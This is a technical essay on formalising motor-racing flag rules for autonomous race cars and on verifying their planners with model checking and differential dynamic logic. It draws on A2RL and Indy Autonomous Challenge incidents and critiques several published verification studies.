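Suppose a red flag follows a yellow one after two seconds. The car from the earlier example has braked for 1.5 of those seconds and is doing 61 m/s. It must stop within 0.5 + 61/10 = 6.6 seconds of the red flag. If it keeps braking, it needs only 6.1 seconds, because its brakes are already on.

If the yellow flag flickers, the car may never have to slow down. When a brief gap interrupts the yellow every five seconds, each new yellow restarts the 5.2-second deadline. Poor radio reception alone could produce this pattern if the software treats a missing message as the absence of a flag. The condition ¬yellow must therefore mean that a different flag has arrived. The ramp also closes most of the loophole, because it requires braking half a second after every yellow.

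A black flag after a yellow one raises the question of whether the yellow speed limit still applies. The official rules set no limit under a black flag until the car reaches the pit lane. If the planner stores only the latest flag, a black flag to one car while the track is still yellow lifts that car's speed limit, and it may drive past an accident at 170 mph. The Las Vegas rules suggest a remedy, because they separate flags about the condition of the track from signals that give a car its role. If a black flag counts as an order to one car, the yellow stays in force beside it, and the planner applies the lowest limit:

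*v*<sub>max</sub> = min(*v*<sub>track</sub>, *v*<sub>car</sub>, *v*<sub>zone</sub>).

The meatball flag also sets *v*<sub>car</sub>, to 85 per cent of the car's top speed or less, and later green flags do not raise it.

### A yellow flag during an overtake

Under the Las Vegas rules, a pass begins when the attacker comes within two metres of the defender on a line that does not cross the defender's. It ends when the attacker has opened a 30-metre gap and crossed the centreline to the inner lane. Only a waving green flag permits a pass, so a yellow flag withdraws permission, possibly while the two cars are side by side.

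If both cars then brake at the same rate from the same speed, they stay side by side. The rule "no overtaking under yellow" has to specify who gives way. Since the Las Vegas rules make the attacker mainly responsible for the safety distance, it is natural to require the attacker to drop back. The formal rule needs two parts, because starting a pass is a decision that the planner can simply not take, while being alongside is a situation that takes time to leave:

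- G(yellow → ¬start), where "start" means that the planner begins a new pass after it has received the flag.
- G((↑yellow ∧ alongside) → F<sub>[0,P]</sub>(behind W ¬yellow)), where P is the time allowed for dropping back.

If the defender holds 80 mph and the attacker 60 mph, the attacker falls back 9 metres every second. The attacker must lose about 35 metres, including a car length, to get from level with the defender to 30 metres behind it, and this takes four seconds. But the defender may settle at 60 mph, the lowest speed the Las Vegas rules permit under yellow. The attacker then cannot drop back without going below the minimum speed. A rule requiring the defender to hold at least 70 mph until the attacker was behind it would remove the conflict.

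Dropping back is also a poor choice for an attacker that is already 25 metres ahead. An engineer can instead require the cars to keep the order they were in when the flag appeared.

### A new zone under the same flag

A car that enters the pit lane under a yellow flag must obey a lower speed limit, even though the flag has not changed. In Harder and colleagues' figures, the limit falls from 65 to 35 mph, and the car must start braking 30 metres before the pit entry. Under a black flag, a car at racing speed must slow from 170 mph to the official 60 mph, which takes about 250 metres. A planner that looks up its speed only when a new flag arrives would miss both changes.

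Making *v*<sub>lim</sub> depend on the zone solves only part of the problem, because the yellow rule gives the car 5.2 seconds to comply. In that time, the car could enter the pit lane at racing speed without violating the formula, and people may be standing there. The pit lane therefore needs a rule without a grace period, G(pit lane → *v* ≤ *v*<sub>pit</sub>). A car can always satisfy this rule because the pit entry is on its map, so it can slow down before the entry or, if it is too close to do so, stay on the track for another lap.

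A black flag requires the car to make progress as well as hold back, and the deadline must allow for the extra lap. Under the Indianapolis rules, race control sends the black flag while the car is on the back straight, which leaves it most of half a lap to prepare.

### Late and lost flags

A rule that starts when the car *receives* a flag places no duty on a car that never receives it. A rule that starts when race control *sends* the flag blames the planner for a failure of the radio. The solution is to split the requirement. The planner must comply within D seconds of receiving the flag, and the network must deliver it within L seconds of sending:

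G(sent → F<sub>[0,L]</sub> received).

Together the two statements guarantee compliance within L + D seconds of sending, provided that race control does not withdraw the flag first. The Indianapolis rules give some idea of L, since they grant a team another attempt if its car makes a safety stop because flag data has been missing for more than ten seconds. With L = 10, the car in the example may take 15.2 seconds to comply and cover more than a kilometre in that time. The rules also grant another attempt after erroneous flags from race control, which is sensible because a planner that obeys a wrong flag is working correctly.

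Even a small difference in delay matters when cars follow each other closely. If two cars are lapping at 170 mph, 30 metres apart, the yellow flag might reach the follower half a second after the leader. Both cars brake in the same way, but the follower does so half a second later. By the time both have slowed to 65 mph, the gap has shrunk by 0.5 × 47 metres, to less than 7 metres. With a difference of 0.64 seconds, the cars touch even though both planners have obeyed the flag rule. The distance rule must therefore take priority over the flag rule and use data from the car's own sensors.

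Flag messages arrive regularly, so a car can measure how long it has heard nothing. The question is what it should assume during the silence. If it keeps obeying the last flag, it may race on for seconds after a yellow. If it treats a silence longer than T seconds as a red flag, the requirement is

G(↑silent → F<sub>[0,S]</sub>((*v* = 0) W restart)),

where "silent" means that no flag has arrived for T seconds. From 170 mph, S is 0.5 + 76/10, or 8.1 seconds. The condition "restart" may be any new message or, as at Indianapolis, a red flag followed by a green one. Harder and colleagues chose a long T so that their car could drive through any stretch of track without reception.

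Stopping is not safe in every race. Motor Sport reported that Constructor University's car lost its connection to the pit wall in the 2024 Abu Dhabi final and was stranded on the main straight. In the 2025 final, another Constructor car stopped in the middle of a corner, possibly for a different reason. According to Autosport, the leader, Unimore's car, tried to avoid it, clipped it and retired. A car alone on the track loses little by stopping, but in a field of six it seems better to treat a short loss of signal as a yellow flag and only a long one as a red flag. The drawback is that the car then slows down wherever reception is poor.

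### Stuck behind a stopped car

In most motor sport a yellow flag also forbids overtaking. The formula G(yellow → ¬overtake) expresses this rule, but cars that obey it can deadlock. If the leading car spins and stops, the car behind may not pass it and has to stop too, and so does the next one. They could then stand there forever without violating any safety rule, because their speed is zero and nobody overtakes.

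In the April 2024 Abu Dhabi final, the leader spun and brought out a yellow flag. Motor Sport reported that two cars then stopped because their programming did not let them pass under yellow, even when the other car was stationary. *A2rl autonomous race cars f1 abu dhabi*, a copy of The Verge's race report, gives the same reason. The accounts differ on which cars got past the spun car, and Kanal, in *Everything we learned from the inaugural A2RL autonomous race*, does not mention the ban on passing. In Kanal's account, Constructor University's car stopped briefly after the spin and then resumed, the yellow flag limited the field to 40 km/h, and the other cars returned to the pits. It took 45 minutes to get all the cars back to the pit lane.

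The missing requirement is one about progress, for example

G((yellow ∧ blocked ∧ clear) → F<sub>[0,30]</sub> ¬blocked).

Here "blocked" means the car is stopped behind a disabled car, and "clear" means there is a safe way past it for the next 30 seconds. Without the "clear" condition, the rule would be impossible to satisfy whenever a wreck filled the track. The 30-second limit is arbitrary.

Adding this rule helps only if the ban on overtaking also gets an exception. Otherwise a car behind a wreck must both pass it and stay behind it, which no planner can do. It is safer to allow overtaking only of cars that race control has declared disabled than of all stationary cars. If cars could pass any stationary car, the third car in a queue could pass the second, which is waiting behind the wreck, and both might pull out towards the same gap at the same moment. The narrower exception requires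 one more message, which can also get lost.

The 60 mph minimum in the Las Vegas rules works as a crude progress rule, since a car that stops on the track under yellow violates it. But if the car ahead has stopped, the follower may neither pass nor stop. The officials can resolve this by sending different flags to the two cars. After a failed pass, for example, the rules let them slow or stop one car with a yellow or red flag so the other can move ahead.

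In the 2025 Abu Dhabi final, racing resumed after the yellow flag that followed Unimore's collision, so the teams or the organisers had evidently found a way around the problem by then.

### Yielding in Abu Dhabi

Lambertini and colleagues describe the rules of that 2025 season. A PIT_OUT flag starts the slow opening laps, during which the leader may drive at most 100 km/h. GREEN removes the speed limit and permits overtaking. YELLOW limits every car to 80 km/h, twice the limit Kanal reported for 2024.

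Another rule takes effect without any flag. When a following car comes within 15 metres, the car ahead must give up the racing line and leave at least 3.5 metres between itself and the edge of the track on the side where the other car wants to pass. A formal version is

G((green ∧ gap < 15) → F<sub>[0,Y]</sub>((room ≥ 3.5) W (gap ≥ 15 ∨ ¬green))),

with distances in metres and Y as the time allowed for moving over. The condition "green" is an addition. Under yellow, cars bunched together at 80 km/h will often be less than 15 metres apart, which is a gap of 0.7 seconds, and without the condition each would have to make room for a car that may not pass.

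The rule depends on what the car's sensors detect behind it, so a missed or false detection has much the same effect as a lost flag. A gap that hovers around 15 metres also switches the duty on and off. An engineer can prevent this by ending the duty only at a larger gap, say 20 metres. Making room does not rule out contact. Al Zaabi (2026) reported in *UAE team Kinetiz triumphs as driverless racing series A2RL makes Imola debut* that the cars of Unimore and PoliMOVE, another Italian team, collided during the race at Imola in September 2026.

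Yielding can also slow a car so much that it has to keep yielding. In the 2025 final, Unimore's car lost more than two seconds while lapping a slower one, and the car behind closed to within 15 metres. Moving off the racing line made Unimore's car understeer, so its software reduced how hard it would brake and accelerate in corners. The car behind therefore stayed close, and Unimore had to keep yielding for four more laps. Those laps took between 58.9 and 59.3 seconds, compared with 58.8 seconds for the last lap before the delay.

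## Model checking the planner's decisions

Once a race rule is written as a formula, a model checker can check it against every run of a planner if the planner's decisions form a finite-state machine. A *state* assigns a value to each variable in the model, for example "flag yellow, target speed 65 mph, car on the track". A *transition* leads from one state to a possible next state, for example when a green flag arrives.

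Suppose the requirement is that the target speed never exceeds 65 mph under a yellow flag. The checker starts with a list of initial states. It takes a state from the list, tests the requirement, computes all possible successors and adds any that have not been on the list before. The model has finitely many states, so the list eventually runs out. If every state passed the test, the requirement holds for runs of any length, since an endless run visits only states that the checker has examined. If a state failed, the checker traces the path back to the start and returns it as the counterexample. A search that explores the states nearest the start first finds the shortest counterexample, which is usually the easiest to understand.

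Progress requirements need a different search, because only an endless run can violate them. In a finite model, such a run must return to a state it has already visited. For "the car eventually enters the pit lane", the checker therefore looks for a path that ends in a loop and never reaches the pit lane.

### State explosion and abstraction

The number of states grows quickly with each added variable because it is the product of the number of values each variable can take. This growth is known as state explosion. A planner with 20 modes that distinguishes seven flags and six track zones has 840 combinations. Twenty yes/no signals, such as "engine running" or "opponent ahead", raise the total to about 880 million. A second car with the same planner squares that number, and a checker that examined a million states per second would need about 25,000 years to cover them all.

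Usually only some of the combinations are reachable, but there can still be many of them. In *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019) modelled a lane-change module from the Swedish software developer Zenuity. Their model had 76 program locations and 20 variables, and combining it with a single requirement gave 1,522,117 reachable states. Modern tools handle that many easily, and theirs took less than a second.

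Abstraction reduces the number of states by merging those whose differences do not matter for the requirement. A car's speed has infinitely many possible values, but for the yellow-flag rule it may be enough to distinguish "at most 65 mph" from "above 65 mph". The merged model must allow every change the real speed could make, so a model car above 65 mph may stay there or drop to 65 mph or below at the next step. Such a model is an *over-approximation*. It contains all the real runs and some impossible ones, so if no run of the model breaks a safety rule, no real run does either.

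However, a counterexample may be a run that is impossible for the real car. In the two-value model, a car can brake forever without dropping below 65 mph, because the model leaves out braking strength. An engineer has to recognise this false alarm and either refine the model or add an assumption about braking and prove it separately.

Symbolic model checkers use formulas, such as "flag = yellow and speed ≤ 65", to describe whole sets of states instead of listing states one by one, and can handle some models with infinitely many states. Engineers can also limit the search to runs of, for example, ten steps. This *bounded* search is often much faster, but it can only find violations, not rule them out, because one might occur at the eleventh step. An *unbounded* search covers runs of every length.

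### A planner written as a state machine

The mission planner in er.autopilot, the racing software of TII EuroRacing, is well suited to model checking. Raji and colleagues list its states, events and transitions in an XML file, from which an open-source tool generates the C++ code. The main states contain substates that depend on the car's position, its engine and actuators, and the signals from race control. The planner decides the car's maximum speed, whether it may overtake, whether it needs a warm-up lap, and how far it must stay behind an opponent it may not pass.

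The team had good reason to make the planner easy to change. The Indy Autonomous Challenge had planned a ten-car race at Indianapolis in October 2021, but changed the rules and held a time trial with two static obstacles instead. The overtaking contest at Las Vegas followed only eleven weeks later.

An engineer could translate the XML file into a model and repeat the check after every rule change. The model would also need the inputs that other programs compute, such as the car's track zone, and would have to let them vary in every way possible on the track. The formula that states the requirement must also change with the rules. If officials lower the yellow-flag limit from 65 to 60 mph and the engineer updates neither the planner nor the formula, the check still succeeds even though the planner now breaks the rules.

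### A worked example: the flag monitor in the HALO paper

Harder and colleagues give a 12-line example of a flag monitor, short enough to check by hand. When a message arrives, the program compares the new flag with the previous one. If the flag has just turned red, yellow or green, the program sends the speed for that colour to the controller. If the flag has not changed, it sends nothing, so that it doesn't override other safety functions.

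The following analysis covers only this published sketch, not the software that ran on the car. That software's lookup table also takes the section of track into account.

The model needs two variables. The flag is green, yellow or red, and the commanded speed is 170, 65 or 0 mph. The flag and the command change in the same step, and the car starts under green at 170 mph. The requirement is

G(flag = yellow → command ≤ 65).

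If the monitor is the only program that sets the speed, the model can reach just three of its nine states: green with 170, yellow with 65 and red with 0. The requirement holds in all three.

The sketch deliberately allows another component to set the speed too, and this changes the result. If that component can choose any of the three speeds at any time, all nine states are reachable, including "yellow with 170", which breaks the requirement. The shortest counterexample has two steps. First, a yellow flag arrives and the command falls to 65 mph. Then the other component, perhaps one that handles overtaking, raises it to 170 mph. Further yellow messages do not lower the command because the flag has not changed, so it can stay at 170 mph for the whole yellow period.

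If a safety function can only lower the speed, six states are reachable and the requirement holds again. But the car may now fail to make progress. If a safety function stops it under a green flag because of a brief sensor fault, nothing raises the speed again until the next flag change.

Some component must therefore restore the speed. Suppose that a stop function saves the current command when a fault begins, holds the command at zero during the fault, and restores the saved value afterwards. The checker finds this run:

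| Step | Event | Flag | Saved speed (mph) | Command (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | Green | – | 170 |
| 1 | A sensor fault begins | Green | 170 | 0 |
| 2 | The flag turns yellow; the monitor sends 65, but the stop function blocks it | Yellow | 170 | 0 |
| 3 | The fault ends | Yellow | – | 170 |

If the flag turns red in step 2 instead, the car sets off at 170 mph under a red flag. Both components do what their designers intended, and the error appears only when the flag changes during a fault, a combination that tests may rarely produce. The stop function is invented for this example. Like HALO's, it holds the target speed at zero for a time, but saving and restoring the old speed is an assumption of the model.

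The sketch leaves two more problems unresolved. First, it does not specify the stored flag's value before the first message. If a programmer cautiously chooses yellow and the command starts at 170, the first yellow message does not count as a change, and the car keeps its speed. Second, the sketch has no branch for a black flag, so if one follows a red flag, the command stays at zero and the car never returns to the pits as ordered. This run satisfies the yellow-flag requirement but violates the progress requirement for black flags.

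The obvious repair, sending the speed with every flag message, could raise the command from 0 to 65 during a fault under yellow, the interference that Harder and colleagues wanted to avoid. If the stop function blocks those messages, the command can still be too high from the end of the fault until the next message arrives.

It is better to keep limits separate from requests. The planner requests a speed, the monitor stores the limit for the current flag, and the stop function sets a limit of zero during a fault and no limit otherwise. The last program before the controller then computes, in every cycle,

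command = min(request, flag limit, fault limit).

This model has 18 states, from three requests, three flags and a fault that is present or absent. The command is 0 or 65 in the six yellow states, so the requirement holds. It is 0 in the nine states with a fault, so the car also stays stopped. When the fault ends, the car follows the current flag and has no old speed to restore. A "no flag yet" value with a limit of zero and an entry for the black flag solve the other two problems.

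The proof still holds if an engineer adds more components that request or limit speeds, because the minimum of several numbers never exceeds any of them. The model can omit these components as long as none of them bypasses the last program. In a real car, that program may read a new flag one cycle late, so the command can still be 170 in the first yellow state. The requirement then becomes G(flag = yellow → X(command ≤ 65)), which the repaired logic also satisfies because each command stays within the limit for the previous step's flag.

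### ARGOS: checking an overtaking planner

Sukhil and Behl (2024), in *ARGOS*, used model checking on a larger racing planner. Their software handles races between two cars and consists of three automata. The main one, also named ARGOS, chooses between five states: standby, race, wait, overtake and defend. AutoPass carries out an overtake, and KAVAL blocks an opponent who tries to pass. These two also have five states each, so the three automata have 125 possible combinations, of which Sukhil and Behl permit eight:

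| ARGOS | AutoPass | KAVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Standby | Disarm | Disarm |
| Race | Disarm | Disarm |
| Wait | Init | Disarm |
| Wait | Disarm | Init |
| Overtake | Pass | Disarm |
| Overtake | Abandon | Disarm |
| Defend | Disarm | Block |
| Defend | Disarm | Fallback |

AutoPass and KAVAL also have a brief "exit" state that signals the end of a manoeuvre. None of the eight combinations includes it, so a literal check would have to either permit it or treat it as part of another state.

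Sukhil and Behl first used MATLAB's verification tools to look for *dead logic* (transition conditions that can never be true) and states that are unreachable as a result. Dead logic can reveal a serious mistake. For example, if the condition for abandoning an overtake could never be true, the car could not give up a failed attempt.

They then compared the planner's possible behaviour with four permitted sequences, one each for a successful overtake, an abandoned overtake, a successful defence and a failed defence. In an abandoned overtake, for example, the car goes from race to wait, pass, abandon, wait and back to race. Checking all three automata together took too much computation. Their states form only 125 combinations, so the difficulty presumably came from inputs such as distances and remaining energy. Sukhil and Behl instead checked AutoPass and KAVAL separately and replaced the overtake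 and defend states of the main automaton with a truth table of the results. This abstraction is sound only if the table includes every outcome that the two automata can produce when they run with the main one.

The checker produced many counterexamples, which they used to redesign the planner. One of them concerned boost energy, a limited budget that lets a car briefly exceed its normal top speed. AutoPass originally abandoned an overtake whenever this energy fell below a threshold, even if the opponent had just stopped defending and the pass could still succeed. The printed repair is

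abandon if (energy < threshold) ∨ ¬(opponent in state 2).

Adding a clause with "or" can only make the condition true more often, so AutoPass still abandons the overtake whenever its energy is low, and the fault remains. Using "and" instead could remove the fault, because the car would then give up only if its energy were low and the way were not clear. The condition for starting a pass also requires the opponent to be in state 2, which suggests that this state means the way is clear.

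Other printed formulas also have errors. A safe planner produces only permitted sequences, so M ⊆ P, where M is the set of sequences the planner can produce and P is the set of permitted ones. Sukhil and Behl state P ⊆ M in words and M ⊂ P in symbols. The version in words means only that the planner can produce every permitted sequence, which doesn't rule out passing and blocking at the same time. They describe a counterexample as a sequence in M but outside P, so they probably checked M ⊆ P.

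The formulas for the four sequences begin with "always race, until wait". Taken literally, "always" keeps the car in the race state forever, so a run that starts in that state could never go on to overtake. These may be printing errors that never affected the MATLAB model, but nobody could repeat the check from the printed formulas alone.

Sukhil and Behl also ran a 25-lap simulation on a virtual copy of the Indianapolis track, using exact positions from the simulator. The car started in second place and was behind its opponent in a passing zone 37 times. It tried to overtake 26 times, completed three attempts, abandoned 21 and left two unfinished because the cars reached the end of the zone. The opponent tried to block nine times. Five blocks succeeded, one was unfinished and three failed, matching the three completed overtakes.

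A printed equation sets the 37 opportunities equal to the sum of the other counts, but 26 + 3 + 21 + 2 is 52. The correct relation is 26 = 3 + 21 + 2, where 26 is the number of attempts to pass. The car did not try to pass in the other 11 opportunities. Sukhil and Behl take the matching totals as evidence that the design is complete, but the totals show that every attempt in this run had a recorded outcome, which is much weaker than a proof about all runs. Some manoeuvres also started or ended outside the intended distances because the path planner was slow. Checking the automata alone would not reveal this, because their transition conditions do not include computing time.

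ARGOS does not show that the car obeys a flag's speed limit. The race flag is one of its inputs, and Sukhil and Behl say the flag sets speed limits, but the checked sequences contain neither flags nor speeds. The only flags in the printed transition conditions are blue, which marks the passing zone, and black, which ends the race. A yellow flag during an overtake would trigger none of these conditions. Another part of the software may enforce the limit, but the check does not cover that part. A suitable requirement would combine the yellow-flag speed rule with a rule that AutoPass must leave the "pass" state after a yellow flag.

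### Checking planners from industry

Model checking has also found faults in commercial road planners. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, König, Heinzemann and colleagues applied it to a motorway behaviour planner that Bosch and Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, were developing. Engineers were still changing the code, and a handwritten model would soon have been out of date, so the team built a chain of tools that derives the model from more than 1,000 lines of C++. A parser translates the code into K2, a simple verification language, and Kratos2 converts this into the input language of the symbolic model checker nuXmv. Comments in the C++ code link the planner's variables to those of a simulated road, so engineers have to adjust these comments only when the planner needs new data.

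The simulated road has three straight lanes. Every second, each other car may switch to a new acceleration between −8 and 6 m/s², start a lane change or abandon one. The model excludes traffic that would make a crash unavoidable. The planner's car can always prevent a collision by staying in its lane and immediately braking at up to 8 m/s². The model also assumes perfect sensors and exact control of the car.

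The requirement was that the car never hits a vehicle in front of it. The checker found two violations:

- The planner considered only the nearest vehicle ahead. When that vehicle moved out of the lane and accelerated, the planner accelerated too, although another car further ahead was braking hard.
- Before a lane change, the planner looked only at the neighbouring lane. It signalled, waited two seconds and moved into the middle lane just as a car from the far lane moved there too.

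König and colleagues replayed both runs in a simulator with the complete driving software and confirmed that the faults were real. They concede that ordinary testing could have found the faults, but with much more effort. They also wrote a planner of about 100 lines with the same two faults, corrected it, and proved that the corrected version never causes such a crash on the simulated road.

The time needed depended on the number of other cars and the type of search:

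| Other cars | Bounded search | Unbounded search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to about 1 minute | 30 seconds |
| 2 | Up to about 1 minute | About 1–7 hours |
| 3 | Up to about 2 minutes | 16.6 hours |
| 4 | Up to about 2 minutes | 5.7 days |
| 5 | Up to about 5 minutes | – |
| 10 | 19.6 minutes | – |

Adding three cars made the unbounded search about 16,000 times slower. The average for three cars comes from only two runs and the figure for four cars from one, and both exclude searches that the team stopped, some after weeks. All the runs in the table used faulty versions of the industrial planner, so the times measure how long it took to find a violation, not how long a proof for a corrected version would take.

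The bounded search finishes within the roughly two minutes the developers allowed, so it can run whenever a programmer submits a change. Scenes with more than two other cars revealed no new faults. nuXmv kept returning essentially the same counterexample until somebody fixed the fault, so the team had to forbid lane changes to find the other fault.

Engineers can learn more about the real car from the counterexamples than they would from a full proof, because they can replay a counterexample in the complete software, while a proof depends on the simulated road. König and colleagues leave open whether one-second time steps are short enough. At 35 m/s, a car travels 35 metres in one step.

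Selvaraj and colleagues translated Zenuity's lane-change module from MATLAB by hand. The module receives a request to move left or right, operates the indicator and passes the command to the path planner. They checked one requirement, that a car changing lanes always moves to the side it has indicated. Earlier work on the module had found a serious fault that let the car indicate right, check the traffic on the right and then move left.

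They used three tools. In Supremica, they wrote the requirement as an automaton that gets stuck if the indicator and the movement disagree, and the tool found a 43-event counterexample that reaches that state. A second model, in the specification language TLA+, gave a counterexample of only five steps, because one step in that model can cover a whole function of the original program.

The third check used a version of the module rewritten in SPARK, a programming language with built-in support for proofs. The programmer states what must be true before and after each procedure, and the tool tries to prove that the code meets these conditions. Several proofs failed, including the one for the indicator rule, and it was unclear whether the code was wrong or the conditions were too weak. The engineers found the counterexamples from the other two tools more useful. But SPARK is good at finding errors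 such as division by zero, which are hard to express in the more abstract models.

Neither study reports checking a speed limit. The Zenuity module manages lane changes. The Bosch and Cariad model covers the decision to move to a faster lane, so a speed-limit check would also need the code that chooses the speed. The limit would be easy to add, since the simulated road already includes the car's speed.

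### Checking choices against beliefs

A detailed model of the surroundings contains many assumptions, some of them hard to notice. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, avoid most of them by checking only whether the decision-making program acts correctly on the information it has. They write this program as a *rational agent* with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. They prove that the agent never accelerates unless it believes that accelerating is safe, rather than that the car never accelerates when doing so is unsafe. If a sensor is wrong, the agent can meet this requirement and still cause a crash.

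Dennis and colleagues' method checks the program itself, so it needs no separate translation. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) describes the tool, AJPF, which extends a model checker for Java programs and accepts requirements about an agent in temporal logic. The method is slow because it runs the actual program along every possible path. Examining 16,609 states of a satellite controller, another of their examples, took almost 79 minutes, whereas Supremica covered 1.5 million states of the Zenuity model in less than a second.

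One of Dennis and colleagues' agents is a cruise control whose goal is to drive at the speed limit. It receives four inputs: whether the distance to the car ahead is safe, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is pressing the accelerator, and whether the driver is pressing the brake. The checker tries every combination, even the accelerator and brake together, which a broken sensor could report. They proved that the agent accelerates only if it believes the distance is safe. A second agent follows the lane rules of the UK Highway Code, keeping left except to overtake on the right. They proved that it changes lane only if it believes this is safe.

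The verification did not cover whether the cruise control agent obeys the speed limit, and the agent's published code would fail such a check. When the driver presses the accelerator and the distance is safe, the agent accelerates without checking whether the car is already at the limit. It also has no plan for slowing down when the limit drops and brakes only if the distance becomes unsafe or the driver brakes, so a car doing 120 km/h could pass an 80 km/h sign without slowing. The code is a short example, but it shows that an agent can have the speed limit as a goal without any proof that it stays within the limit.

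Larger parts of the Highway Code also exist in a form that a program can use. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, analysed all 307 rules of the code and wrote 313 rules for a separate advisory program. Some of the original rules had to be split into several parts, while others, such as the advice against tinted glasses, did not apply to a driverless car. The car sends the program its beliefs and intentions, and the program returns actions labelled "must" or "should". In poor visibility, for instance, the car must have its headlights on and should have its fog lights on.

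A rule applies only if the car reports all the beliefs that the rule mentions. If the car does not detect poor visibility, it gets no advice about headlights. A speed-limit rule would have the same weakness if the car missed a sign.

The advisor does not check whether its recommendations conflict. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes finding such conflicts with UPPAAL, a model checker for automata with clocks, and deriving an agent's plans from the same models. Collenette and colleagues expect such a check to be practical for their rules too, since only a few are legally binding. The car makes the final decision and may ignore the advice, so they recommend checking the rules first, then separately checking whether the car follows them. For the second check, they suggest a virtual driving test, which covers only the scenarios the examiners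 choose.

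## Proofs that include the car's motion

A model checker can confirm that a planner commands at most 65 mph under a yellow flag. But a car doing 170 mph when the command changes takes time to slow down, and a model that contains only flags and commands does not determine how long. A proof about the car's actual speed must include its braking. It must also cover the time between the planner's decisions, because the car's speed can change then too. At 170 mph, a car travels 1.5 metres between two runs of a planner that runs 50 times a second.

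A *hybrid system* is a model that combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. It covers every moment of that motion, whereas the simulated motorway that König and colleagues used for model checking moved its cars in one-second steps.

### Reading a hybrid program

Differential dynamic logic, which André Platzer developed, is a language for describing hybrid systems and proving statements about them. It describes a system as a *hybrid program*, which looks like ordinary code except that some lines are differential equations. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, introduce the logic with a car that tries to hold a target speed. With the target written as *u*, and with a ban on reversing added, their program reads:

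| Line | Program | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( if *v* ≤ *u* then *a* := *A* else *a* := −*b*; | If the speed is at or below the target, accelerate at rate *A*; otherwise brake at rate *b* |
| 2 | *t* := 0; | Set a clock to zero |
| 3 | *x*′ = *v*, *v*′ = *a*, *t*′ = 1 & *t* ≤ *T* ∧ *v* ≥ 0 | Let the car move for at most *T* seconds, without reversing |
| 4 | )∗ | Repeat lines 1 to 3 any number of times |

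A prime marks a rate of change, so *x*′ = *v* means the position *x* changes at the rate *v*. The conditions after "&" must hold throughout the motion, which therefore ends after *T* seconds at the latest. The motion may end at any earlier moment, so a statement that is true at the end of every such phase is true at every moment of the drive. The program also covers a controller that runs at irregular intervals, as long as no interval is longer than *T*.

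The notation [program] φ means that φ is true after every possible run of the program. The claim that a car which starts at or below *u* never exceeds it is

*v* ≤ *u* → [program] (*v* ≤ *u*).

This claim is false because a car travelling at exactly *u* passes the test in line 1, accelerates for the whole interval and ends at *u* + *AT*. With *A* = 3 m/s² and *T* = 0.02 seconds, the excess is 0.06 m/s, but with half a second between decisions it is 1.5 m/s. The excess does not matter to Quesel and colleagues, whose car only aims for *u* as a target speed. If *u* is a limit, the test must be *v* + *AT* ≤ *u*.

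Larger programs leave some choices open. The symbol ∪ lets the program follow either of two branches, and *a* := ∗ gives *a* any value. A test, written ?F, discards every run in which F is false. For example, "*a* := ∗; ?(−*b* ≤ *a* ≤ *A*)" picks any acceleration the car can physically produce. A proof must hold for every remaining choice, so it covers a family of controllers. It does not cover the discarded runs, so Quesel and colleagues advise that a test should fail only for behaviour the real system cannot show.

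KeYmaera and its successor KeYmaera X are theorem provers for this logic. They break a claim down into smaller ones until only arithmetic remains. No tool can settle every question about hybrid systems automatically, and the user often has to supply the invariant for a loop.

### Braking for a lower limit

Suppose a lower limit *u* begins at position *L*. The requirement is that the car's speed is at most *u* once it has reached *L*:

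*x* ≥ *L* → *v* ≤ *u*.

This formula is too weak to serve as an invariant. A car doing 170 mph one metre before a 65 mph zone satisfies it and is certain to violate it a moment later. The invariant has to exclude such states, so it requires that the car is either slow enough already or far enough away to slow down at rate *b*:

*v* ≤ *u* or *v*² − *u*² ≤ 2*b*(*L* − *x*).

The proof has three parts. First, the car must satisfy the invariant at the start, which is an assumption. Second, the invariant must imply the requirement. It does, because once the car reaches *L* the right-hand side is zero or negative, so *v*² can be at most *u*². Third, every pass through the loop must preserve the invariant, whether the car brakes or accelerates.

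If the car brakes at rate *b*, its speed changes at rate −*b*, so *v*² changes at rate 2*v* × (−*b*) = −2*bv*. The position grows at rate *v*, so the right-hand side, 2*b*(*L* − *x*), also changes at rate −2*bv*. Both sides fall equally fast, so an inequality that held when braking began continues to hold. If the car was already at or below *u*, braking keeps it there. Comparing rates of change like this is called differential induction, and it works without solving the equations of motion.

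Acceleration needs more care, because the controller cannot change its mind for up to *T* seconds. By then the car may be doing *v* + *AT* and have travelled *vT* + *AT*²/2. The invariant must still hold at that point, so the car may accelerate only if *v* + *AT* ≤ *u* or

(*v* + *AT*)² − *u*² ≤ 2*b*(*L* − *x* − *vT* − *AT*²/2).

The test only needs to check the end of the interval. During acceleration, the left-hand side of the invariant grows and the right-hand side shrinks, so if the inequality holds after *T* seconds, it also held at every earlier moment. With this test in line 1 of the program, the proof is complete. The test is also as permissive as possible, because if both parts fail, the car could end the interval unable to slow to *u* in time by braking at *b*.

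If a car doing 170 mph approaches a 65 mph zone with *b* = 10 m/s², the invariant requires it to start braking at least about 247 metres before the zone, the braking distance calculated earlier. To be allowed another 0.02 seconds of acceleration at 3 m/s², the car must be at least 249 metres away. If the controller ran only twice a second, the car would have to be at least 296 metres away.

The guarantee depends on *b*. If the brakes deliver only *b*′, the left-hand side of the invariant falls at the rate 2*b*′*v*, while the right-hand side still falls at 2*bv*, and the inequality soon fails. A car that starts braking at the last permitted moment then reaches the zone at a speed *v*<sub>L</sub> given by

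*v*<sub>L</sub>² = *u*² + (1 − *b*′/*b*)(*v*² − *u*²).

The table shows what happens to a car that starts to brake 247 metres before the zone because its controller assumes 10 m/s²:

| Actual braking (m/s²) | Distance needed (m) | Speed on entering the zone (mph) | Distance driven above 65 mph in the zone (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 247 | 65 | 0 |
| 9 | 274 | 82 | 27 |
| 8 | 308 | 96 | 62 |
| 6 | 411 | 119 | 164 |

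A 10 per cent shortfall in braking puts the car 17 mph over the limit. The effect is so large because a braking car loses the most speed per metre near the end of braking. The controller cannot compensate because it is already braking as hard as it can. The last row is for a car using 80 per cent of its sideways grip in a corner, as in the yellow-flag example.

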